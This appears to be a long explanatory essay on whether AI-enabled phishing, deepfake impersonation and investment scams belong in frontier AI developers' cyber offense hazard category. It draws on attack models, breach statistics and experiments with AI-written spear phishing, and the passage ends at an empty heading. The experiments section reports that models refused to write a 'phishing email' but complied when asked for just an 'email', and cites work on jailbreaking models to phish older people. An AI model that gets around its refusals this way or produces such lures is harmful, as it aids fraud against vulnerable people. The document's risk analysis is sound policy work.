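# Whether AI-enabled social engineering, phishing and fraud belong in the cyber offense hazard category

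## What are social engineering, phishing and fraud, and what is a hazard category?

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into revealing information, granting access or sending money. IEEE's reference entry *Social Engineering (security)* traces it through centuries of fraud and espionage. It became a serious concern in computer security in the 1990s and 2000s, as attackers found that they could get past good technical defences by fooling people who had authorised access. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) can now do parts of this work, such as writing emails, copying voices and keeping up a chat.

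AI developers and governments sort the dangers of advanced AI into hazard categories, such as biological weapons and cyber offense. Cyber offense covers AI that helps people attack computer systems or attacks them itself. Some developers add harmful manipulation, meaning AI that changes people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm. Developers decide what to test, limit and report largely by category.

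Attacks that work by deceiving people fit these categories poorly. Stealing a password by email looks like cyber offense because it gives the attacker a way into a computer, but a scammer who uses a cloned voice to persuade a clerk to make a bank transfer does not break into any system. Some classification schemes count both as cyber, some put the second under persuasion or fraud, and some leave the second out.

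### The main kinds of deception

Official definitions of social engineering differ on whether it includes fraud. The glossary entry *social engineering* from NIST, the US standards agency, collects several definitions from official documents. One covers only tricking someone into revealing information "that can be used to attack systems or networks". Another, from NIST's guidelines on digital identity, adds "committing fraud". A phone call that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings is social engineering under the second definition but not the first.

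*Phishing* is sending deceptive messages to many people, such as an email to fifty thousand customers that appears to come from their bank and has a link to "confirm" their details. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to a chosen person, such as an accountant who receives a "revised invoice" naming the client she is working for that week. TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks* defines *voice phishing*, or vishing, as social engineering by telephone. For example, a caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud team asks for the six-digit code that has just arrived on the victim's phone. *Pretexting* is inventing an identity and a story that give the victim a reason to comply, as when a stranger rings a company's help desk and claims to be a new employee locked out on his first morning. Most of the other techniques involve some pretexting.

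The definitions in NIST's *phishing* vary with what the phisher wants. Some mention bank account numbers, while others describe luring a person to a counterfeit login page and using what they type there to impersonate them on the real one. Only the second kind of phishing necessarily gets an attacker into an account.

*Business email compromise* targets companies that regularly pay by wire transfer. For example, a thief posing as a supplier's usual contact writes that the supplier has changed banks, and the company sends its next payment to the thief. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, defines this as a scam that works through "social engineering or computer intrusion techniques". The term therefore applies whether the thief broke into the supplier's mailbox or only imitated it.

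Other scams run for weeks or months and mostly target private individuals. In a *romance scam*, for example, a man pays for emergency surgery for a girlfriend he has met only online. In an *investment scam*, the girlfriend asks for nothing and offers to show him how she trades cryptocurrency.

The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type and groups many of the types under two headings. "Cyber-enabled fraud", which includes business email compromise and investment fraud, accounted for $17.7 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported for 2025. "Cyber threats" consists of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), data breaches, malware, ransomware and SIM swaps, with reported losses of roughly $518 million in total. The gap is partly due to undercounting, because the ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repair costs, and some victims report no loss.

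The FBI's grouping of these crimes is odd. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another handset. The FBI defines this as "unsophisticated social engineering" but counts it as a cyber threat. It counts business email compromise as fraud, even when the crime began with a computer intrusion. Phishing, the most common crime type, with 191,561 complaints, belongs to neither category. It is not among the sixteen types that add up to the fraud total.

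The FBI also tags complaints that mention AI, and in 2025 it received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. The tag shows only that a complaint mentions AI, and many victims do not realise that AI played a part, so it is a poor measure of how much criminals use AI. Hong Kong's police keep no such count for blackmail. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, a written reply to a legislator in July 2026, gives 2,143 blackmail cases over seventeen months but no figure for those involving AI, on the ground that AI is "not an independent category of crime".

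### What a tracked category sets in motion

For an AI developer, a hazard category brings duties as well as statistics. A *frontier framework* is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by that December, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies differ considerably but share a basic sequence of steps, which OpenAI sets out clearly. OpenAI calls a danger that its framework covers a "tracked category".

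A company starts with a threat model, a specific account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm (by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, for example). It then uses the threat model to set a threshold, the level of capability at which it must act. OpenAI has two thresholds: "High", for a model that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical", for a model that opens an unprecedented route to severe harm.

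Staff then test models against the threshold, typically during training, before release and afterwards. Seven of the twelve policies commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability in these tests, because a less thorough test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and must keep it under suitable security during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

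The remaining element is accountability, and all twelve policies provide for some internal or external oversight. Governments have begun to add their own rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk.

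If a danger falls outside the tracked categories, its framework does not require a developer to write a threat model, run a test or hold back a release. The developer may still forbid the use and close offending accounts.

The threat models METR finds most often in policies are biological weapons, automated AI research and cyberoffense. Its example of cyberoffense is attacks on critical infrastructure. Some policies also cover advanced persuasion, for which the example is election interference. Using a faked voice to steal the money in one company's bank account resembles neither example.

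### Four cases

In a phishing intrusion, an attacker picks an employee, reads what she and her company have put online, and writes an email she has good reason to open. The email links to a copy of the company's login page, where she types her password. The attacker then uses the password to log in to the real page. An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system or account, and the stage at which the attacker first gets in is called initial access. The work after that is technical. The attacker moves to other machines, copies valuable files and runs ransomware, which locks the company's computers until it pays. The deception may take minutes in an operation that lasts weeks, but this operation could not have started without it.

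In an **impersonation payment**, a faked voice or video of an executive leads an employee to send money, and nobody breaches a system. The best-known example is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, a finance employee in the Hong Kong branch received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He joined a video conference with people he took to be the finance chief and other colleagues, and over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The money was gone by the time the police received a report on January 29, according to the Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

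*LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's June 2024 reply to a legislator, describes the case without naming the firm. It reports the police's view that the fraudsters recorded the video conference in advance, using public video clips and the voice of the officer they were impersonating. The employee and the fake officer did not interact. The fraudster gave the instructions, ended the meeting under some pretext and sent further payment orders by instant message.

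The government did not name the tools in its reply, and the case was still under investigation at that point. Arup confirmed in a statement carried by Tech Monitor that the criminals had used fake voices and images. The fraud the police described could have been carried out with face and voice synthesis, without the kind of chatbot that frontier frameworks mainly govern. In the World Economic Forum interview *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said he had tried making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software out of curiosity. He said it took him about 45 minutes and was not very convincing.

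Greig called the incident "technology-enhanced social engineering" and not quite a cyberattack, because the criminals had not compromised any systems or affected any data.

Similar frauds have followed. In May 2024 a fake finance chief spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong, over a transfer of nearly HK$4 million. In October 2026 the chief executive of a Singapore-based firm authorised a $36.3 million transfer for a supposed acquisition after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026).

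An FBI warning divides cryptocurrency investment scams into four steps: approach the victim, build trust, introduce the investment, and steal the funds. Scammers approach victims through a dating app, social media or a text message to a "wrong number", then spend weeks in friendly or romantic chat. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions warns that they often wait several months before mentioning money. The scammer then claims a talent for cryptocurrency and coaches the victim through a first deposit on a website that the criminals control. The site displays fake profits, which lead the victim to deposit more. Victims who try to withdraw are told to pay taxes and fees first, but they don't get their money back even if they pay.

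The FBI put losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion in 2025, and attributes much of this fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the chats with victims. AI matters to the scheme because its main input is labour. The FBI describes scammers using AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient.

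An **influence campaign** uses AI-written messages to try to shift a population's political views. An operator chooses an issue and an audience, has a model write many posts in different voices, publishes them through accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens, and produces more of whatever gets a response. Readers may lose nothing, and the messages may even be true, with only the speaker's identity faked.

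### Three tests that give different answers

These cases can be grouped in at least three ways: by means (code or deception), by target (a system, a person or a population) and by result (access, money or changed beliefs).

| Case | Means | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing intrusion | Deception, then code | A person, then a system | Access, then data and money |
| Impersonation payment | Deception | A person | Money |
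| Investment scam | Deception, with a fake trading site | A person | Money |
| Influence campaign | Persuasion under false identities | A population | Changed beliefs |

The means test doesn't clearly classify the phishing intrusion, in which the attacker obtains a password by deception and then uses it to hack. The hacking is a reason to separate it from the other three cases, but all four begin with a person believing a message, which is a reason to group them. The same difficulty arises in Hong Kong, where law reformers distinguish cyber-dependent crimes, such as illegal access to data, from cyber-enabled crimes, which are traditional crimes that computers extend in scale or reach. The Hong Kong government gives setting up a phishing website as an example of a cyber-enabled crime, although the usual purpose of a fake login page is illegal access.

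Sorting by target separates the cases more clearly. The phishing intrusion reaches a computer system, the payment and investment scams go no further than a person, and the influence campaign targets a population. Sorting by result depends on which event counts as the result. The phishing intrusion stands alone if the result is access, but it is one of three crimes for money if the result is the ransom payment.

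A small change to the Arup case shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose the first email had linked to a counterfeit login page, and the fraudsters had used the employee's stolen credentials to make the 15 transfers themselves. The criminals, the victim and the loss would be the same, and the fraudsters would still need the skill to write a message that a wary finance employee believes. But the case would now involve an intrusion, so under the target test it would count as cyber offense instead of fraud.

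The hazard category changes even though the AI's contribution does not, which can seem absurd. It can also seem right, because companies stop intrusions and false payment orders in different ways, and testing whether a model can break into networks reveals little about whether it can imitate a finance chief. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) leans towards the inclusive view, using AI-augmented phishing as its worked example of a cyber risk. Greig's description of the Arup fraud leans the other way. Strictly, the two are compatible, since phishing often ends in an intrusion and the Arup fraud did not.

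The question is whether the cyber offense hazard category for AI should include all attacks that work by deceiving people, only those that let an intruder into a system, or none.

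## How do standard models of cyberattack treat the deception of people?

Security teams break cyberattacks into steps to work out where to stop them. The two best-known models are the kill chain, from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and ATT&CK, from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Engineers designed both for attacks on computer networks. AI developers have borrowed from this work. Google DeepMind, for example, built an evaluation of its models' cyber abilities around the stages of an attack.

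### The kill chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of Lockheed Martin, sets out the kill chain, which has seven stages. In reconnaissance, the intruder picks a target and gathers information such as email addresses. In weaponization, they hide malicious code in something that looks harmless, typically a PDF or an Office document. Delivery gets the document to the victim, often as an email attachment. In exploitation, the code runs, usually through a flaw in the victim's software. Installation puts a lasting back door on the machine. Command and control is the connection through which the intruder operates the machine from outside. In the last stage, "actions on objectives", the intruder carries out their goals, such as copying files or moving on to other machines.

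Each stage depends on the one before, so a defender who blocks any of them defeats the attack. Three of the four cases involve theft, and they line up with the stages like this:

| Stage | Phishing intrusion | Impersonation payment | Investment scam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Read what the employee and her company post online | Collect public video of the executive | Often none, since a "wrong number" text can go to anyone |
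| Weaponization | Build a copy of the login page | Make the fake video | Build the fake trading site |
| Delivery | Send the email | Send the message and hold the call | Send the first text, then chat for weeks |
| Exploitation | The employee types her password | No code runs | No code runs |
| Installation | Back door on company machines, if needed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Command and control | Remote operation of those machines | Nothing | Nothing |
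| Actions on objectives | Copy files, run ransomware | The employee sends money | The victim sends money |

The phishing intrusion fits the model imperfectly, because Hutchins and colleagues had in mind a document carrying malware, and a fake login page carries none. An attacker with a password can log in as the employee and may not install anything until much later. But the model was meant to cover everything the attacker does after logging in.

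The two frauds stop fitting the model at the exploitation stage. In the 2011 paper, an intruder can exploit the user instead of a software flaw, but the user's mistake still triggers the intruder's code, and the Arup fraudsters had no code to trigger. The last row seems to match only because "actions on objectives" is a broad phrase. In the model, an intruder takes these actions from inside the network, whereas in the frauds the victim takes them. The kill chain also has no step at which a defender could act between the video call and the bank transfer, when a phone call to the real finance chief would have stopped the fraud.

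### MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers have done in real attacks. Its *tactics* are attackers' goals, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and the *techniques* listed under each tactic are ways of reaching that goal. An attack need not use every tactic or follow their order. The current version, released on October 13, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' ordinary computers and online services (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). The first three tactics are reconnaissance, resource development (acquiring web domains, accounts and tools) and initial access. Most of the others cover what an intruder does once inside, such as running code, stealing more passwords and moving between machines. The last, impact, covers damage such as encrypting files.

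Deception is scattered across four tactics:

| Technique | Tactic | What the attacker wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing for Information | Reconnaissance | Data, frequently passwords |
| Phishing | Initial Access | A way into the victim's systems |
| Impersonation | Stealth | Some action by the target, such as a payment |
| Financial Theft | Impact | Money |

MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing for Information* (2020) covers messages meant to collect data, including passwords, and reserves "Phishing" for messages meant to run malicious code. In the phishing intrusion, the email that steals the employee's password therefore counts as reconnaissance. Initial access comes later, when the attacker logs in with the password, a technique ATT&CK calls Valid Accounts. The boundary is blurry in practice, because the Phishing entry also gives advice on spotting fake sign-on prompts. ATT&CK also has an entry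 for each later step of the intrusion, from exploring the network to locking the files and demanding a ransom.

MITRE has twice widened the catalogue's coverage of deception. In October 2023 it added financial theft and voice phishing, in what MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2023) calls a "minor scoping change". A MITRE engineer said in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v14 released* (2023) that the new techniques "may not have a direct technical component".

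The second change came in April 2026, when MITRE split a large tactic called Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the release notes for ATT&CK v19. It also created a technique named Social Engineering under Stealth. The existing entries for impersonation and email spoofing became sub-techniques of it, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, while phishing stayed under Initial Access. The Social Engineering entry covers tricking users into password resets and "financial approvals", and mentions AI-enabled voice calls. Its place under Stealth makes some sense, since an action that an authorised user takes willingly leaves few technical traces. The same version added entries for fake text and synthetic audio and video. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research consortium that MITRE runs, reproduces the text entry, which lists phishing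 and financial theft among the uses of fake text. Malicious code has a separate entry.

ATT&CK has entries for the start and end of a fraud in which criminals use a fake video of an executive to obtain a payment. Studying the executive counts as reconnaissance, the fake video has its own entry, and the Impersonation entry describes deceiving victims into sending money and links this to Financial Theft. Between the impersonation and the theft, the fraudsters never gain access to a system, run code or move through a network, so most of ATT&CK's entries do not apply.

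The investment scam gets even less attention. MITRE ATT&CK's *Financial Theft* (2023) mentions "pig butchering", the criminals' name for fattening up a victim with false profits before taking everything. But of the 28 groups, malware and campaigns it lists as examples, most involve ransomware or cryptocurrency theft. Only one description, for the group SilverTerrier, mentions business email compromise, and none mentions pig butchering. The entry recommends approving payments outside email and training users, which helps companies but does little for individual victims. It also classifies the harm as a loss of "availability", a term security engineers normally apply to access to systems or data. That is accurate for stolen savings, but it suggests that MITRE had to fit the crime into a scheme designed for something else.

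### MITRE's separate model for fraud

In April 2026 MITRE's consortium published a separate catalogue for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework or F3. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that fraud needed its own catalogue because it includes behaviours that ATT&CK lacks, such as preparing accounts, manipulating transactions and extracting value. Two of F3's seven tactics are new. Positioning means collecting or altering data after gaining access, to prepare for the theft. Monetization means turning stolen assets into money the criminal can use. F3 reuses ATT&CK techniques where suitable ones exist.

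*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) requires every incident to include a "cyber-based technique" such as phishing or malware, and excludes fraud that is purely physical, social or on paper. The institution must also be able to see each technique's effects, and the first release concentrates on banks. The Arup fraud probably qualifies, since it opened with a deceptive message. The investment scam is harder to fit, because the bank sees a customer log in correctly and pay someone, while the months of chat that explain the payment happen on a dating app or WhatsApp.

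The *Scam Kill Chain Framework*, a model of scams from the Finnish security company F-Secure, treats psychological manipulation as a separate stage and divides it into methods such as asserting authority, seduction and gradual commitment. Its final stage includes the victim transferring funds directly to the scammer. These steps make up most of an investment scam, and ATT&CK has no comparable breakdown of them.

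Specialists who tried to describe fraud with a cyberattack model found that they needed another one, F3, which gives some support to separating fraud from intrusion. But they wrote F3 partly because banks split the work between fraud and security teams, and criminals exploit the gap. MITRE (2026) presents F3 as a way to connect the two, so it does not prove that fraud is unrelated to cyber offense.

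### How many breaches begin with deception?

For 2025, the two most widely cited annual reports don't support the common claim that most cyberattacks start by fooling someone, at least if "start" means the first recorded way the attacker got in.

The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and firms that investigate break-ins, supplied the data. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) states that specific details of a case are often missing.

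Security Point Break (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, and by abusing credentials such as stolen passwords in 13%. Exploitation was the most common route, ahead of phishing and pretexting. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) slightly overstates the shift when it describes hackers as moving "from tricking people to exploiting systems". Part of the fall in credential abuse happened because Verizon started counting pretexting separately, and pretexting became more common as a way into ransomware and extortion attacks.

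Classifying breaches by their first step also understates the role of stolen passwords. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some point, three times the share that began with it. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that humans contributed to 62% of breaches, but Verizon counts honest mistakes as well as deception, so this figure is a poor estimate of social engineering.

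The other report comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions for clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that exploits began 32% of intrusions in 2025 and voice phishing 11%. Email phishing fell from 14% in 2024 to 6%, according to Mandiant's summary of the findings. A news digest, Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, puts stolen credentials at 9%. The picture changes for attacks on cloud services (software and storage that a company rents online), for which SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's figures:

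| First way in | All Mandiant cases | Cloud cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software exploits | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |

About one in six of the intrusions Mandiant investigated began with phishing by phone or email, as did more than one in three of those in the cloud. SecurityWeek attributes voice phishing's share of the cloud intrusions largely to two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, so that share could change quickly if police arrest a few of their members or other gangs copy their methods.

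Verizon's and Mandiant's figures differ partly because they cover different victims. Verizon pools cases from many organisations, while Mandiant sees companies that hire a specialist firm. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that Mandiant's percentages cover only investigations where someone could identify the way in, so an attack that leaves few traces may not be counted. The periods covered also differ by two months.

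Verizon and Mandiant also sort deception differently. Verizon uses a shared vocabulary called VERIS, in which phishing always involves getting data from the victim and pretexting is a dialogue built on an invented scenario. According to the notes in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1598 Phishing for Information Mappings*, a fake Google login page isn't really pretexting in this sense. Mandiant divides phishing by channel, into voice and email. If a caller poses as an employee to get a password reset, Verizon could classify the call as pretexting and Mandiant could classify it as voice phishing.

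Neither source can trace every stolen password back to its theft. Criminals called initial access brokers buy and sell stolen credentials, which may have come from a phishing page or from malware that copies saved passwords. When a ransomware gang buys a password and uses it, an investigator may see only a valid login. More intrusions therefore probably depend on deception than visibly begin with it, though nobody knows how many more.

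These figures show almost nothing about fraud that involves no intrusion. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is disclosed to an unauthorised party. Arup's chief information officer said the criminals who stole HK$200 million from the company affected no data, so the theft would not count as a breach.

### Crimes that need a computer and crimes that use one

Criminologists have a similar problem with the word "cybercrime". A 2013 review for the UK Home Office by Mike McGuire and Samantha Dowling makes the same distinction as Hong Kong's law reformers, between *cyber-dependent* crimes such as hacking, which need a computer, and *cyber-enabled* crimes such as fraud, which don't. The criminologist David Wall has proposed testing a crime by imagining it without the internet. Ransomware would disappear, but a false payment order would still be possible, because a fraudster could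 have sent one by telegram.

By this test, the impersonation payment, the investment scam and the influence campaign are all cyber-enabled. The phishing intrusion combines a cyber-enabled act, lying to the employee, with a cyber-dependent one, breaking into the network. The distinction therefore works better for individual acts than for whole operations. It also has little to do with severity, since a cyber-enabled fraud can take a family's savings and a cyber-dependent crime can be as minor as a teenager defacing a school website.

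The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, the main international treaty on the subject, draws a similar line. Article 2 of the convention, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires members to outlaw *illegal access*, meaning intentional access to all or part of a computer system "without right". Countries may add conditions, such as requiring that the intruder got past a security measure. The convention groups illegal access with other offences against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems.

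Article 8, on computer-related fraud, belongs to a separate group. It applies when someone dishonestly causes another person to lose property, for their own or someone else's gain, by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing computer data or by interfering with how a system works. The drafters were mainly worried about criminals who manipulate data processing, such as a thief who alters a bank's records to move money.

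In the phishing intrusion, logging in with the stolen password is illegal access, even though the password is correct. The Arup payment fits neither article well. The employee was authorized to use the payment system and entered the transfers himself. Because the fraudsters deceived him rather than the computer, ordinary fraud is the more natural charge. If they had stolen his credentials and made the transfers themselves, both articles could apply.

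Prosecutors can handle that overlap easily because they can charge one person with several offences. An AI developer could similarly assess a phishing attack under both cyber offense and fraud. Payments obtained by deception that don't count as cyber offense are a harder problem if the developer's framework doesn't cover fraud.

### Does the first step decide the category?

The best argument for putting deception in cyber offense is that an intruder has to succeed at every step, so the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose an attacker gets into one in ten target companies by phishing and completes the theft in one in five of those. They succeed against 2% of their targets. An AI model that doubles their success at phishing raises this to 4%, and so does a model that doubles their success once inside, so it would be strange to treat only the second model as a cyber risk. Jackson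 and colleagues reason along these lines when they treat phishing as part of cyber risk and propose estimating how AI changes both attackers' behaviour and the outcomes.

The calculation somewhat overstates the importance of phishing. Attackers who fail to fool an employee can exploit unpatched software or buy a password, and many apparently already do, judging by the Verizon and Mandiant figures. Better phishing adds less when attackers have another way in. Still, at a company with well-maintained software, the easiest way in may be to deceive the help desk, and voice phishing was the most common way in for cloud attacks. The argument is sound for deception that leads to an intrusion.

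Phishing may count as cyber offense when it is a step in an intrusion, but that reasoning doesn't extend to deception that leads to something else. Looking up a finance chief on LinkedIn comes even earlier than phishing, and it can be the first step in an intrusion, a fraud or a sales call. Sharing a first step doesn't put these in the same hazard category. The later steps differ, and so do most of the defences. ATT&CK recommends antivirus software and network monitoring against phishing, and independent approval of payments against financial theft. User training is the main measure common to both, and the one a convincing fake is most likely to defeat.

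So the kill chain gives a reason to count the phishing intrusion as cyber offense, but not the impersonation payment. The obvious other argument for including the payment is that it takes the same skill, but a shared skill is a loose basis for a category, because writing convincingly in someone else's voice is also most of what an influence campaign requires. A developer could still reasonably test for that skill once, since the message has to convince whether it asks for a password or a transfer.

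## How much does AI improve phishing, impersonation and scams?

Whichever category these attacks belong in, a developer deciding how seriously to take them needs to know the *uplift*: the added success, scale or saving that an attacker gains from using a model. An attacker's profit from a campaign is roughly

profit = N × (p × q × m − c) − F

where N is the number of people targeted, p is the chance that a target takes the bait, q is the chance that this leads to money, m is the average sum stolen, c is the cost per target and F is the cost of setting up. AI can raise p or lower c, and a lower c makes a larger N worthwhile. Most experiments measure only p, usually as the share of people who click a link.

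The effect differs between the parts of an attack:

| Part of the attack | What AI mainly changes |
| --- | --- |
| Finding targets | Cost per attempt, since software does most of the research |
| Writing the lure | Cost per attempt, and success compared with a generic message |
| Holding the conversation | The number of victims one worker can handle, and possibly success |
| Faking a voice or face | Success per attempt, when the victim knows the person |
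| Collecting the gain | Little so far |

### Finding targets and writing the lure

The best-known trial first appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), and later in a journal as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 101 people in and around universities, who gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". One group got lightly edited spam, and 12% clicked the link. A second group got an email written by human phishing experts, and 54% clicked. For a third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and then wrote and sent a tailored email, and 54% also clicked. When humans could correct the tool's work, the click rate rose only to 56%.

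A sample of 101 participants is too small to show that AI matches human experts, though people often cite this result as proof. Each group had about 25 people, so one person's click moves the rate by four points. The experts wrote a broad invitation to a research project instead of researching each target. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails. Those 11 had a click rate of 72%, which leaves about 5 clicks from the other 13, or 38%. The jump from 12% to 54% is measured against spam, which a competent scammer without AI would also beat.

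The claim that AI saves attackers time and money is easier to believe. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves preparing phishing emails by hand for four targets, which took 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. The AI tool did the same job for about four cents. Its profiles of targets were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for just an "email", since a good phishing email can differ from an honest one only in the sender's intent.

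AI scored lower in a much larger trial. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software started with only an email address, read the top five search results and wrote a tailored message.

| Email | Recipients | Clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
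| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, written by hand | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. Part of that gap probably comes from differences between the recipients, because personalised emails went only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff with none. When the researchers sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information online, about 6% clicked on average, with subgroups ranging from 3.3% to 7.6%. Compared with that average, personalisation raised clicks by roughly two-thirds. This estimate is also imprecise, because each subgroup had only about 100 people.

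A senior security researcher, given the same information as the AI and spending seven minutes per target, wrote messages that did more than twice as well. The AI software ran on freely available models that the team hosted itself and chose without much testing, so Czybik and colleagues regard 10% as a lower bound. Heiding and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of its time. Current models are far better than those used in either trial, and the gap may have closed, but neither trial tested them.

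AI-written phishing emails without personal details worked as well as those by communications professionals in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), according to the summary in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). The 2024 study covered roughly 9,000 university employees and used emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation.

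More information about a target does not always make a phishing email more effective. In the German trial, people with the most material online were the least likely to click on a personalised email (6.3%, against 12.7% for those with the least). *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that may partly explain this, in which details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to the channel made people suspicious. GPT-4o wrote phishing emails to 180 working Americans at four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level still raised the odds that someone said they would click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so the survey is better evidence of why phishing emails convince people than of how often they do.

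Older people lose a great deal to fraud. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

In a trial of AI-written phishing emails, twelve older people clicked a link. Heiding and Lermen describe them as "compromised", though clicking was all they had done. The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but not that they work better than a scammer's own, because nobody received a human-written email for comparison. Emails from Meta's models drew eight of the twelve clicks, but according to the Reuters report on the trial, carried by Carrier Management (2025), the results do not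 measure how well the chatbots deceive people relative to one another.

### What one victim costs

Heiding and colleagues published enough figures to calculate an attacker's cost per victim with and without automation. The table uses their estimate of the average global wage, $2.25 an hour.

| | By hand | Automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Labour per email | $1.13 | $0.04 |
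| Web domains and computing per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Total per email | $1.14 | $0.09 |
| Targets who click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Clicks that lead to a payment | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| Emails needed per victim | 79 | 79 |
| **Cost per victim** | **$89** | **$7** |

The attacker takes an estimated average of $136 per victim, for a profit of about $47 by hand and $129 with automation. But at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, each victim costs the attacker about $1,360 by hand, a heavy loss, and about $50 with automation.

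Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At the lower wage, an attacker recovers this after about 9,900 targets, and automation becomes more profitable than writing emails by hand at about 15,600. Heiding and colleagues, however, put the second figure at around 5,000, which is hard to reproduce from their inputs. Writing to 15,600 people by hand would take one person nearly four years of full-time work, so for a small gang, automation may matter more for making a campaign of that size possible than for the margin on each email.

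The weakest number in the table is the 2.35%. It is a median rate at which clicks turn into sales in legitimate online marketing, used here because no credible figure exists for phishing. If it is wrong for phishing, the dollar amounts are wrong too, but the ratio between the two costs doesn't change because both columns use the same rate.

Automation's thirteenfold cost advantage depends on the tool writing as well as the experts, and in the German trial it didn't. An automated email there cost about $0.03 and one in ten got a click, which comes to $0.30 per click. Seven minutes of human work at $2.25 an hour costs $0.26, which comes to $1.08 per click at a click rate of 24.2%. Automation is still cheaper, but by a factor of between three and four.

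How much AI helps depends on the crime. Someone running thousands of small scams benefits greatly from the cheap labour it provides. The Arup fraudsters could have afforded months of manual research, but they needed AI to make a more convincing fake.

### Holding the conversation

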